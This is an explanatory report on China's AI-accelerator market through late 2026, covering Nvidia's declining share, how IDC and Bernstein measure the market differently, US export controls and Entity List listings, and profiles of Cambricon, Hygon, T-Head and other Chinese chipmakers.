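# Chinese AI Chipmakers Other Than Huawei: Their Market Shares as Nvidia's Fell, up to Late 2026

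## What the market-share figures count, and who the vendors are

China is among the largest markets for AI accelerators, the data-centre chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, once supplied nearly all of China's accelerators. US export rules have since kept its best chips out of the country, and the Chinese government has pushed buyers towards domestic suppliers. Huawei, the telecommunications company from Shenzhen, has become the largest of these suppliers. About ten other Chinese companies sell accelerators.

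The ranking of Chinese AI chipmakers behind Huawei depends on whether market share is measured in money or in chips shipped. Cambricon and Hygon lead in money, according to a forecast for 2026 by the brokerage Bernstein. T-Head, the chip-design unit of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, leads in chips shipped. The market researcher IDC gave T-Head 7% of shipments in the first half of 2026, ahead of Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The two sources differ far more on Nvidia, which has 34% in IDC's count and 8% in Bernstein's forecast, as TMTPost reported in *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Both figures were still being cited in October 2026, often without an explanation of how they differ.

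### What an accelerator does and what it needs

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and using it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An accelerator does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. "Accelerator" can mean either the chip or the card that carries it. "Chip" is even less precise, because the word can mean one piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole packaged device, as the research group Epoch AI points out in a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 910C each have two large computing dies in one package, so counting dies would give twice the number that counting packages would.

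Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training makes a model from data, and for the largest models it requires tens of thousands of connected chips that constantly exchange results. Inference runs the finished model for users and can be done on much smaller groups of chips. Chinese vendors are stronger in inference. Tom's Hardware, in *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, reported that China had to roll back demands that companies train on domestic chips, because these offered no clear alternative to Nvidia's. A vendor's share of all accelerators combines both uses, so it can rise several points without any sales for training.

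A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable parallel processor descended from the chips that draw images on a screen. Nvidia, AMD, Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads make accelerators of this type. IDC puts chips designed more narrowly for AI in a separate class, non-GPU accelerators, which engineers often call ASICs, or application-specific integrated circuits. Units in this class slightly outnumbered GPUs in the first half of 2026, and Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 95% of them, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Other sources classify the chips differently. Tom's Hardware describes T-Head's products as graphics cards, and the Taipei research firm TrendForce divides Chinese supply into "domestic GPUs + proprietary ASICs", which seems to put Huawei and Cambricon on the GPU side.

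An accelerator's computing dies sit idle while they wait for data, so its speed depends on its memory. Large accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the computing die and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. HBM is scarce in China, and Epoch AI considers it the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei responded by offering the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same computing die. The 950PR probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory and moves 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT uses HBM and moves 4. The 950PR suits the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's prompt, because that stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. Generating the answer needs the higher bandwidth of the 950DT. Despite these differences, each chip of either version counts as one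 in a count of units.

Having high-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't guarantee that a card performs well. T-Head's Zhenwu 810E has 96 gigabytes of an older generation of HBM, with a bandwidth of about 700 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware. That is less than a quarter of the bandwidth of the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules.

Most accelerator companies design chips and pay a foundry, which manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which US export controls prevent from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. Cambricon also plans to rely primarily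 on SMIC, according to the consultancy ChoZan's *China AI Chips*. Huawei and Cambricon therefore compete for production lines as well as customers, and a small vendor can lose market share just because the foundry has no room for its orders.

Software matters as much to buyers as the chip itself. Developers have written much of the world's AI code with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and that code must be translated or rewritten to run on other companies' chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, so customers get less of the chip's theoretical speed. Kunlunxin instead offers a layer that translates CUDA programs for its own hardware. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, projects that Chinese vendors will hold about 13% of the world market in 2026, and attributes this small share to poor manufacturing yields, unreliable HBM supply and reliance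 on CUDA.

### Unit share and value share

A vendor's unit share is its part of the number of accelerators shipped in a period. Its value share is its part of the money spent on them. Suppose that a market has two vendors and each ships 100,000 accelerators in a year, one at $10,000 apiece and the other at $40,000. Each has a unit share of 50%. Buyers have paid the cheaper vendor $1 billion and the dearer one $4 billion, so the value shares are 20% and 80%. The general rule is

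value share = unit share × (the vendor's average price ÷ the market's average price).

In the example, the average price across the market is $25,000. The more expensive vendor charges 1.6 times that, so its 50% share of units amounts to 80% of the market by value.

Actual chip prices also differ in this way, though they are hard to pin down. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and, lacking an authoritative price, assumes $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. Huawei's average price per chip is probably much lower. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million units that year, which works out at $8,000 each. This figure is rough because production is not the same as sales, but it suggests that multiplying a vendor's shipments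 by the price of its best chip can overstate its revenue.

The rule also shows that price can explain little of the disagreement over Nvidia's share. For 34% of units to make up 8% of value in the same period, Nvidia's cards would have to sell for less than a quarter of the market's average price. That could happen only if most of them were old or very cheap.

Neither measure accounts for computing power. Epoch AI converts each company's worldwide output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million units for 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. IDC and Bernstein don't publish a comparable conversion for the smaller Chinese vendors with their market-share figures.

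### What goes into the count

Some accelerators in China are never sold on the open market. An in-house chip is one that a cloud company designs mainly for its own data centres, as T-Head does for Alibaba. TrendForce counts these chips separately. Its forecast for China's AI servers in 2026 gives Chinese chip suppliers 56%, chips that internet companies design themselves 23%, and foreign suppliers 21% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Excluding in-house chips raises the foreign share from 21% to 27%, even though purchases are the same.

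The choice affects which company ranks second. TrendForce names Huawei and Cambricon as the leading Chinese suppliers, and T-Head's chips presumably belong in its other category. IDC ranks all of them in one list, with T-Head ahead of Cambricon. In-house chips also complicate shares measured by value, because a transfer between two parts of Alibaba may not have a market price. An analyst then has to estimate one or leave the chips out.

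Analysts also differ on which cards are good enough to count. DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators for cloud data centres and expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, a rise of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. For 2025, IDC gave Chinese vendors nearly 41% of some 4 million cards, or about 1.6 million, according to a Reuters report by Pan and Chen (2026). Part of the difference may lie in method, but much of it is probably cards that fall below the DIGITIMES threshold. Including less powerful cards raises the market share of companies that sell many modest inference cards and lowers that of Huawei, to which DIGITIMES gives more than half of the domestic market.

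It is unclear whether Nvidia's market share includes smuggled cards. The United States bars the export of Nvidia's B200 and B300 to China, as Tom's Hardware notes, but smuggling is common. The news portal 凤凰网, in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), observed that IDC does not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the company's share in China at zero. He and IDC are almost certainly counting different goods. Huang may mean only what Nvidia can now sell to China directly, while IDC may include cards that reached the country through third parties.

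The figures also cover different periods. IDC calculated its 34% for January to June 2026 after those months had ended, while Bernstein's 8% is a December 2025 forecast for all of 2026. IDC's half-year figure excludes chips that arrive later, such as Huawei's 950DT, which the company scheduled for the fourth quarter.

Forecasts in this market have missed by wide margins even a few months ahead. In May 2025, TrendForce expected foreign suppliers to end the year with about 42% of China's AI server market, down from 63% in 2024, according to SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). A year later, TrendForce put the 2025 figure at 34%. That eight-point difference is larger than the share IDC gives T-Head or any other Chinese vendor behind Huawei, so forecasts with errors that large are little help in ranking those vendors. Estimates for the recent past also vary.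 Bernstein's December report put Nvidia's 2025 share at 54%, while the trade site MarketScale, relaying a later account of Bernstein's forecast, gives roughly 40%.

Surveys of buyers are more forward-looking, but they record intentions. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon. Companies that evaluate a chip may not order it, and the sample mostly omits internet companies, which are the largest buyers.

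### The vendors

IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers. The ten that come up most often are listed below, after the two American companies. Four of the smaller ones, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame, are together nicknamed China's "four little dragons" in GPUs (Global Times, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026).

- Nvidia designs the GPUs that dominate AI training worldwide, and the CUDA software that goes with them.
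- AMD, short for Advanced Micro Devices, is Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, and Bernstein expected it to take about 12% of the Chinese market in 2026.
- Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system.
- Cambricon, in Beijing, designs AI chips for sale to other companies, chiefly the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690.
- Hygon sells ordinary server processors alongside GPU-type accelerators that it calls DCUs, a pairing that Architects' Tech Alliance's *2026 China GPU Chip Industry* credits with steady profits.
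- T-Head is Alibaba's chip-design unit and the maker of the Zhenwu 810E, which Alibaba unveiled in January 2026.
- Kunlunxin is the chip company of Baidu, the search-engine operator, which announced the M100 and M300 accelerators in November 2025.
- MetaX, in Shanghai, designs GPUs and said in June 2026 that volume sales of its new C600 had begun.
- Moore Threads, a Beijing company whose founders came from Nvidia, makes GPUs for graphics as well as AI.
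- Iluvatar CoreX, also in Shanghai, designs GPUs for data centres and ranks below the larger Chinese vendors in IDC's count for 2025.
- Biren is another Shanghai designer of data-centre GPUs.
- Enflame, in Shanghai as well, designs accelerators for cloud computing and has the internet company Tencent as a major shareholder.

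## Before 2025: the Chinese chipmakers start while Nvidia holds the market

Nvidia supplied about 95% of China's AI accelerators in the early 2020s, according to Jensen Huang, and about 66% in 2024, according to Bernstein. Most of the Chinese vendors already had chips on sale when the decline began, but they sold very few. US export rules of October 2022 and October 2023 limited the performance of the chips Nvidia could sell in China. Other US measures cut several of its Chinese rivals off from TSMC, the foundry they relied on.

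### Nvidia's share from 2021 to 2024

Huang has given different dates for Nvidia's 95% share. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taiwan that it had fallen from 95% four years earlier to 50%, according to Axios (2025). *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (Vaid, 2025) reports that he dated the 95% to the start of Joe Biden's presidency, in January 2021. In an Associated Press interview quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he placed it before the export controls, without naming a year. The 2022 date comes from Chinese media, where ifeng's *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026) gives Nvidia 95% and Huawei's Ascend chips 3% for that year, with no clear source for either number.

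Huang doesn't specify whether his 95% figure is based on revenue or number of chips. He also had a reason to favour a high starting figure, since he was arguing that the export controls had failed. Even so, 95% is plausible. Cambricon's revenue in 2022 was about 730 million yuan, a little over $100 million. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, although that includes gaming cards and other products.

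Bernstein's figure of 66% for Nvidia's share in 2024, reported in KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*, has a firmer basis. It seems to belong to the same series as the 8% forecast, so it presumably measures spending. It is 29 points below Huang's 95%, but this is only a rough guide to the fall because the two figures may not describe the same market. TrendForce's 63% for all foreign suppliers in 2024 is lower than Bernstein's figure for Nvidia alone.

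Nvidia's sales in China grew even as its market share fell. Its revenue there rose to about $10.3 billion in the year to January 2024 and $17.1 billion the year after. Cambricon's 2024 revenue was about 1.2 billion yuan, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's Chinese total. Cambricon can therefore have taken very little of the share Nvidia had lost by 2024. Most of that share probably went to Huawei.

### The export rules of 2022 and 2023

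In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its two best data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the new H100, to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* suggested that Nvidia could offer the slower A30 instead. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that handles export licences, followed with a general rule.

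Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and leaving out its connection to memory. It also had to reach 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed:

score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second.

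A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other GPUs run at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had in effect set its limits at about the A100's level. The licence requirement took effect on 21 October 2022, and BIS would normally refuse applications.

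The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by changing one of them. It made the A800, which does arithmetic as fast as the A100 but has slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with the same change. The slower links hamper training across thousands of chips but make little difference to a job that fits on one. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) called the change a "clever tweak". Baidu and other Chinese internet companies ordered up to $5 billion of these chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Morningstar's *Nvidia*. The rule thus gave Chinese chipmakers little new business, since customers could still buy chips close to Nvidia's best.

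BIS came to the view that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It therefore dropped the link-speed condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it released on 17 October 2023. BIS kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, and added a second measure:

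performance density = score ÷ die area in square millimetres.

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The density measure stopped buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia's small L4 card, for example, scored only about 1,940 but needed a licence because its compact die gave it a density of about 6.6.

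BIS also created a middle band of chips for which exporters only had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection. The band covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The table shows how both rules applied to Nvidia's chips, with scores and densities calculated from their published specifications.

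| Chip | Score | Density | Link to other GPUs (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | free | licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | free | licence |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 6.6 | none | free | licence |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | not yet on sale | free |

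Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its score was just below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2, so it avoided even the notification band. It did arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed. But the rule no longer restricted links and had never restricted memory, so the H20 kept the H100's full link speed and had a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. This made it weak for training models but good for generating their answers. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one (Nvidia, 2025).

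The 2023 rule reduced Nvidia's sales to China almost at once. On 23 October 2023 the US government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to the A800, the H800 and three other products, according to Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter ending in January 2024. Morningstar cites an estimate that China had until then provided 20% to 25% of the company's data-centre revenue.

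Chinese vendors now had to match much lower computing speeds, but their products at the time often fell short even of the H20. Cambricon's MLU370-X8, a card with two Siyuan 370 chips, performs 96 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 148 trillion for the H20. Its memory delivers 614 gigabytes a second, less than a sixth of the H20's bandwidth. To benefit from the rule, the Chinese companies needed a more powerful generation of chips and a foundry that could make them.

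Getting chips manufactured was harder, because the same performance limits applied to Chinese designs. Since 2022, BIS has claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology if they reach those limits and are going to China. A Shanghai company ordering a powerful accelerator from TSMC therefore faced much the same restriction as Nvidia. After the 2022 rule, Biren reportedly cut the published data-transfer speed of its TSMC-made BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second but, like Nvidia, kept the chip's computing performance.

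### Cambricon

Cambricon grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Two brothers there, Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, studied circuits for neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI. Their 2014 design, DianNao, had hardware for the multiplications and additions these networks require. It also had separate small memories for the inputs, the network's stored numbers and the results, so it used less time and energy moving data than an ordinary processor with one general-purpose memory system. The brothers founded Cambricon in 2016.

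Cambricon's first product, the Cambricon-1A, was a design for one part of a phone chip. Huawei licensed it for the Kirin 970 processor of 2017, where it handled tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, and used its successor in the Kirin 980 of 2018. Huawei provided about 98% of Cambricon's revenue in each of those years. In 2019 Huawei switched to its own design, Da Vinci, which it also used in its Ascend accelerators, which competed with Cambricon in data centres. Huawei's share of Cambricon's revenue fell to about 14% that year.

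Cambricon had already begun selling chips of its own. It released its first data-centre card in 2018, the Siyuan 270 for inference in 2019 and the Siyuan 290 for training soon afterwards. The Siyuan 370, released in 2021, put two computing dies in one package. Local governments were important early customers, and Cambricon supplied whole computing centres to cities that wanted an AI industry. These contracts raised its revenue in 2019 even as its income from Huawei disappeared. But the contracts were large and irregular, because a city that had built its centre might not order another for years.

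Internet companies were harder to win over, partly because of the software. Programmers write code for Cambricon's chips in the company's own language, BANG C, and often decide which data to place in each of the chip's small memories and when to move it. Such code can run very efficiently, but a team with years of CUDA programs would have to rewrite the parts that run on the accelerator, and few would do that while Nvidia's A800 was available.

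On 20 July 2020, Cambricon listed its shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It lost money every year through 2024.

| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 444 | 1,179 |
| 2020 | 459 | 435 |
| 2021 | 721 | 825 |
| 2022 | 729 | 1,257 |
| 2023 | 709 | 848 |
| 2024 | 1,174 | 452 |

Cambricon's 2019 loss came largely from shares given to employees. Its losses in the following years came mainly from research, on which it spent more than its entire revenue each year up to 2023. Its revenue also hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, while Nvidia's sales in China grew fast. Cambricon had its first full year of profit in 2025.

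### Hygon

Hygon began with a licence from AMD. In 2016 AMD agreed to share its server-processor technology with THATIC, a Chinese investment company, for $293 million plus royalties. The technology included the x86 instruction set, the basic commands that most servers use. Very few companies have the right to make x86 processors, and a Chinese supplier with that right could sell to government offices and banks without asking them to replace their software.

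AMD and THATIC set up two joint ventures. AMD held 51% of the first, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, which kept the licensed technology under AMD's control. THATIC held 70% of the second, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which designed the processors for Chinese customers. Their first product, the Dhyana, closely resembled AMD's server chip of the time. THATIC later became Hygon, which is now listed in Shanghai.

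Hygon began selling its DCU (deep computing unit) in 2021. The DCU works like other GPUs. The server's main processor copies data into the card's memory and starts a small program called a kernel. Thousands of copies of the kernel run at once, each on a different piece of the data. The chip groups these copies, called threads, into bundles, and the threads in each bundle carry out the same instruction together. When one bundle has to wait for data, the chip switches to another that is ready, so its arithmetic units stay busy.

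CUDA programs have the same structure, so they are comparatively easy to move to a DCU. Hygon's software builds on ROCm, AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA. ROCm includes a programming interface called HIP, whose commands match CUDA's almost one for one. For example, cudaMalloc, the CUDA command that reserves memory on the card, becomes hipMalloc. A conversion tool makes most of these substitutions automatically, and the programmer then compiles the result for the new chip.

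The conversion isn't complete. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while the DCU, like AMD's data-centre GPUs, uses groups of 64, so code that assumes 32 may run slowly or give wrong results. Engineers also have to rewrite any parts that use Nvidia's lowest-level instructions, which tend to be the parts most carefully tuned for speed. Still, a Hygon customer starts with a program that mostly works, while a Cambricon customer may have to write new kernels first.

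AMD said the 2016 licence was for server processors, and it's unclear how much of the DCU's hardware, as opposed to its software, comes from AMD. Sales of the processors also funded the accelerators. Hygon has made a profit every year since 2021, when the DCU brought in about a tenth of its revenue. It listed on the STAR Market on 12 August 2022 in far better financial health than Cambricon.

### T-Head, Kunlunxin and the GPU start-ups

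Alibaba set up T-Head in September 2018, combining its own chip researchers with C-Sky, a Chinese processor designer it had bought. T-Head presented its first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, a year later. The chip only did inference, and Alibaba used it for jobs such as sorting the product photos sellers upload to its shopping sites. The work was predictable and Alibaba controlled the software, so T-Head didn't have to support every program an outside customer might bring.

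Kunlunxin started inside Baidu, which had experimented for years with programmable chips to speed up its search engine. Baidu announced the first Kunlun chip in 2018, and Samsung manufactured it. A second generation went into production in 2021, the same year Baidu made the unit a separate company with outside investors. Baidu remained its main customer.

T-Head and Kunlunxin had a considerable advantage because their parent companies needed many accelerators. They could develop their chips on real work before they had to win any outside sales. Their chips also replaced ones that their parents would otherwise have bought, probably from Nvidia. In its 2024 annual report, Nvidia named Alibaba and Baidu among the cloud companies that design chips for their own use, and Huawei, AMD and Intel among its rival suppliers. Its examples did not include Cambricon or Hygon.

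Most of the GPU start-ups began between 2018 and 2020, when investors expected a Chinese alternative to Nvidia to become valuable. Iluvatar CoreX started earlier, in 2015, and began selling a data-centre GPU in 2021. Former AMD employees founded Enflame in 2018 and MetaX in 2020. Zhang Wen, previously president of the AI company SenseTime, founded Biren in 2019. Moore Threads started in 2020 under Zhang Jianzhong, a former Nvidia vice president, according to KrASIA. The start-ups' engineers already knew how to design a GPU, but each company also needed its own software and a foundry with an advanced process, which was usually TSMC.

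### The Entity List and the loss of TSMC

The performance limits applied to any Chinese customer, while the Entity List names particular organisations. Suppliers need a US licence to send those organisations anything covered by American export law. BIS normally refuses licences for the Chinese chipmakers on the list, even for weak chips.

Hygon was the first of the accelerator companies to be affected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), in force from 24 June 2019, named Hygon's parent company, spelled "Higon", and both joint ventures. BIS also listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, which had acknowledged having military customers. It listed Hygon mainly because it considered Sugon the majority owner. AMD could no longer support Hygon, which had to base later processors on the generation it already had. The trade press thought the measure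 hurt AMD too, as in MacSurfer's *US Entity List bans hit AMD joint venture*.

The 2019 listing did not by itself stop foreign foundries from working for Hygon. BIS closed most of that gap in October 2022 by adding "footnote 4" to the entries of 28 Chinese organisations, including Hygon and Sugon. Footnote 4 extends the licence requirement to goods made outside the United States if specified American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. TSMC uses American machines, so a chip it makes for a footnote 4 company requires a US licence even if the design is entirely Chinese.

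Cambricon came under the same restriction on 16 December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) accused it of acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation. BIS listed ten Cambricon companies, by DIGITIMES' count, and the academy institute where the founders had worked. The listing blocked access to technology made anywhere in the world with US equipment, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*. TSMC had made Cambricon's main data-centre chips, so the company had to move production to China and adapt its designs to a different factory's process. That took time and engineers, which helps to explain why revenue didn't grow in 2023.

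The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added Biren and Moore Threads to the Entity List on 17 October 2023, the day it released stricter performance limits. This time its stated reason, in *Entity List Additions* (2023), was that the companies were developing advanced computing chips, which could help others build weapons. It did not allege that they had supplied the military. Both companies received footnote 4 designations and lost access to TSMC's manufacturing.

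Footnote 4 also formally covers transfers within China, so a Chinese foundry that uses American machines would need a licence to supply these customers. Washington has much less power to enforce this rule against SMIC than against TSMC, and SMIC became the listed companies' obvious replacement for TSMC.

Some of the others kept access to TSMC for longer. MetaX and Enflame were not on the list at the end of 2024, and both reportedly submitted less powerful chip designs to TSMC in late 2023 to stay within the performance limits. In November 2024, TSMC told Chinese designers of AI chips that it would stop supplying them with chips made on its 7-nanometre and more advanced processes. This came after investigators found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020.

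## 2025: Nvidia's H20 is cut off and the Chinese vendors sort into ranks

Nvidia lost its main product for China, the H20, in April 2025 and never fully got it back. According to IDC, it still shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million accelerator cards shipped there that year, more than all the Chinese vendors combined. Huawei shipped about half of the Chinese vendors' total. T-Head came second among them, largely because Alibaba needed its cards. Cambricon sold fewer than half as many as T-Head but still had by far the best year in its history.

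### The H20 between Washington and Beijing

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to a stock-market filing (NVIDIA, 2025), the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits did not cover either, so Nvidia could not use the H20's design approach again. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Commerce Department applied the same restriction to AMD's MI308, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

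Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It expected to write off $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, but booked a charge of $4.5 billion. The analyst Richard Windsor said the H20 was too slow to sell well outside China, according to Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*.

The US ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack".

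Beijing's objections became the main obstacle to H20 sales. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible hidden tracking or shut-off functions in the chip. Nvidia denied that it had any. In August the government told Chinese technology companies to stop using the H20, according to *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (Paoli, 2025). By then Nvidia had received licences for a few Chinese customers but had shipped nothing under them. It had also agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales, though the arrangement was not yet final.

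Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in late July. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if the political problems eased, but they came to about $50 million, roughly 1% of sales in the quarter to April. In September the regulator also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer card that Nvidia had designed for China.

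American policy explains the gap in H20 sales from April to July, and Chinese policy explains most of it afterwards. Washington could end its ban with one announcement, as it did in July, but pressure from Beijing gave buyers a longer-lasting reason to learn to use domestic chips. President Donald Trump's decision in December to allow sales of the stronger H200 didn't remove that pressure.

### Cambricon's first profitable year

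Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.88 billion yuan, about 44 times the 64.8 million yuan of a year earlier, according to its half-year filing (寒武纪, *2025年半年度报告摘要*, 2025). The increase of more than 4,300%, which made headlines, was so large mainly because Cambricon had sold almost nothing in the first half of 2024. It took in 1.11 billion of that year's 1.17 billion yuan in the second half, and its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.6 times that amount. Stacy Rasgon, who covers chipmakers at Bernstein, told Paoli that the company had gone from "tiny to small".

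According to 寒武纪's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), its revenue for the whole year was 6.50 billion yuan (about $900 million). That was 5.5 times the 2024 figure. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter before the ban were five times 寒武纪's revenue for the whole year.

| 2025 | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,111 | 355 |
| April–June | 1,769 | 683 |
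| July–September | 1,727 | 567 |
| October–December | 1,890 | 455 |
| Whole year | 6,497 | 2,059 |

Cambricon made its first quarterly profit in the last quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce, so by December 2025 it had been profitable for five quarters in a row. Government subsidies accounted for 263 million yuan of its 2025 profit. Without them and other one-off items, it would have earned 1.77 billion yuan. The improvement came almost entirely from sales. Research spending rose by only 9%, so as revenue grew it fell from 91% of revenue to 18%.

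Cambricon's recovery started while Chinese companies could still buy H20s freely. Its revenue in January to March, before the licence requirement, was already nearly as high as in the whole of 2024. The recovery coincided with the arrival of a new chip in quantity and with a surge in demand for inference after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China's NVIDIA Cambricon* called the April restrictions "nothing short of a salvation" for the company. They did not start the recovery, but they probably contributed to the 59% rise in the second quarter.

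Cambricon's growth then nearly stopped. *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (Zheng, 2026) reports that revenue in the last quarter was only 7% higher than in the second, and that profit fell twice in a row, by 17% and then 20%. Weak demand is unlikely to have been the cause, since Beijing was telling companies to avoid the H20 at the time. A shortage of finished chips is more likely. Cambricon's inventories rose from 1.77 billion to 4.94 billion yuan over the year, mostly because it bought more raw materials. This used so much cash that its operations had a net outflow of 498 million yuan, even though the company made a profit. It was evidently preparing to make many more chips than it was able to sell in 2025.

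Cambricon also publishes the number of chips and cards it sells, which few of its competitors do regularly. It sold 117,436 in 2025, about three times as many as in 2024. Revenue grew faster, so the average revenue per unit rose from about 30,000 yuan to 55,000 ($7,700). Most of that increase probably came from a shift in sales from older, smaller chips to its best one. Goldman Sachs had expected it to ship 145,000 units in 2025, and TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* cites an expectation of about 142,000. Actual sales were 17% to 19% lower.

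Cambricon's five largest customers accounted for 88.7% of its revenue in 2025, down from 94.6% in 2024. The largest spent 1.70 billion yuan, or 26% of the total, and the second-largest spent 1.40 billion. Four of the five were new customers that year. This makes Cambricon's revenue hard to predict, since it could fall by a quarter if the largest customer switched to another supplier or to its own chips.

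Cambricon doesn't name these customers, but the largest is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Chinese internet companies often buy accelerators already installed in servers, so Cambricon's accounts may record some of ByteDance's purchases as sales to server makers. If so, Cambricon depends on ByteDance for more than 26% of its revenue. ByteDance was an obvious customer for an independent supplier because, unlike Alibaba and Baidu, it had no chip of its own in large-scale use in 2025.

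### The Siyuan 590

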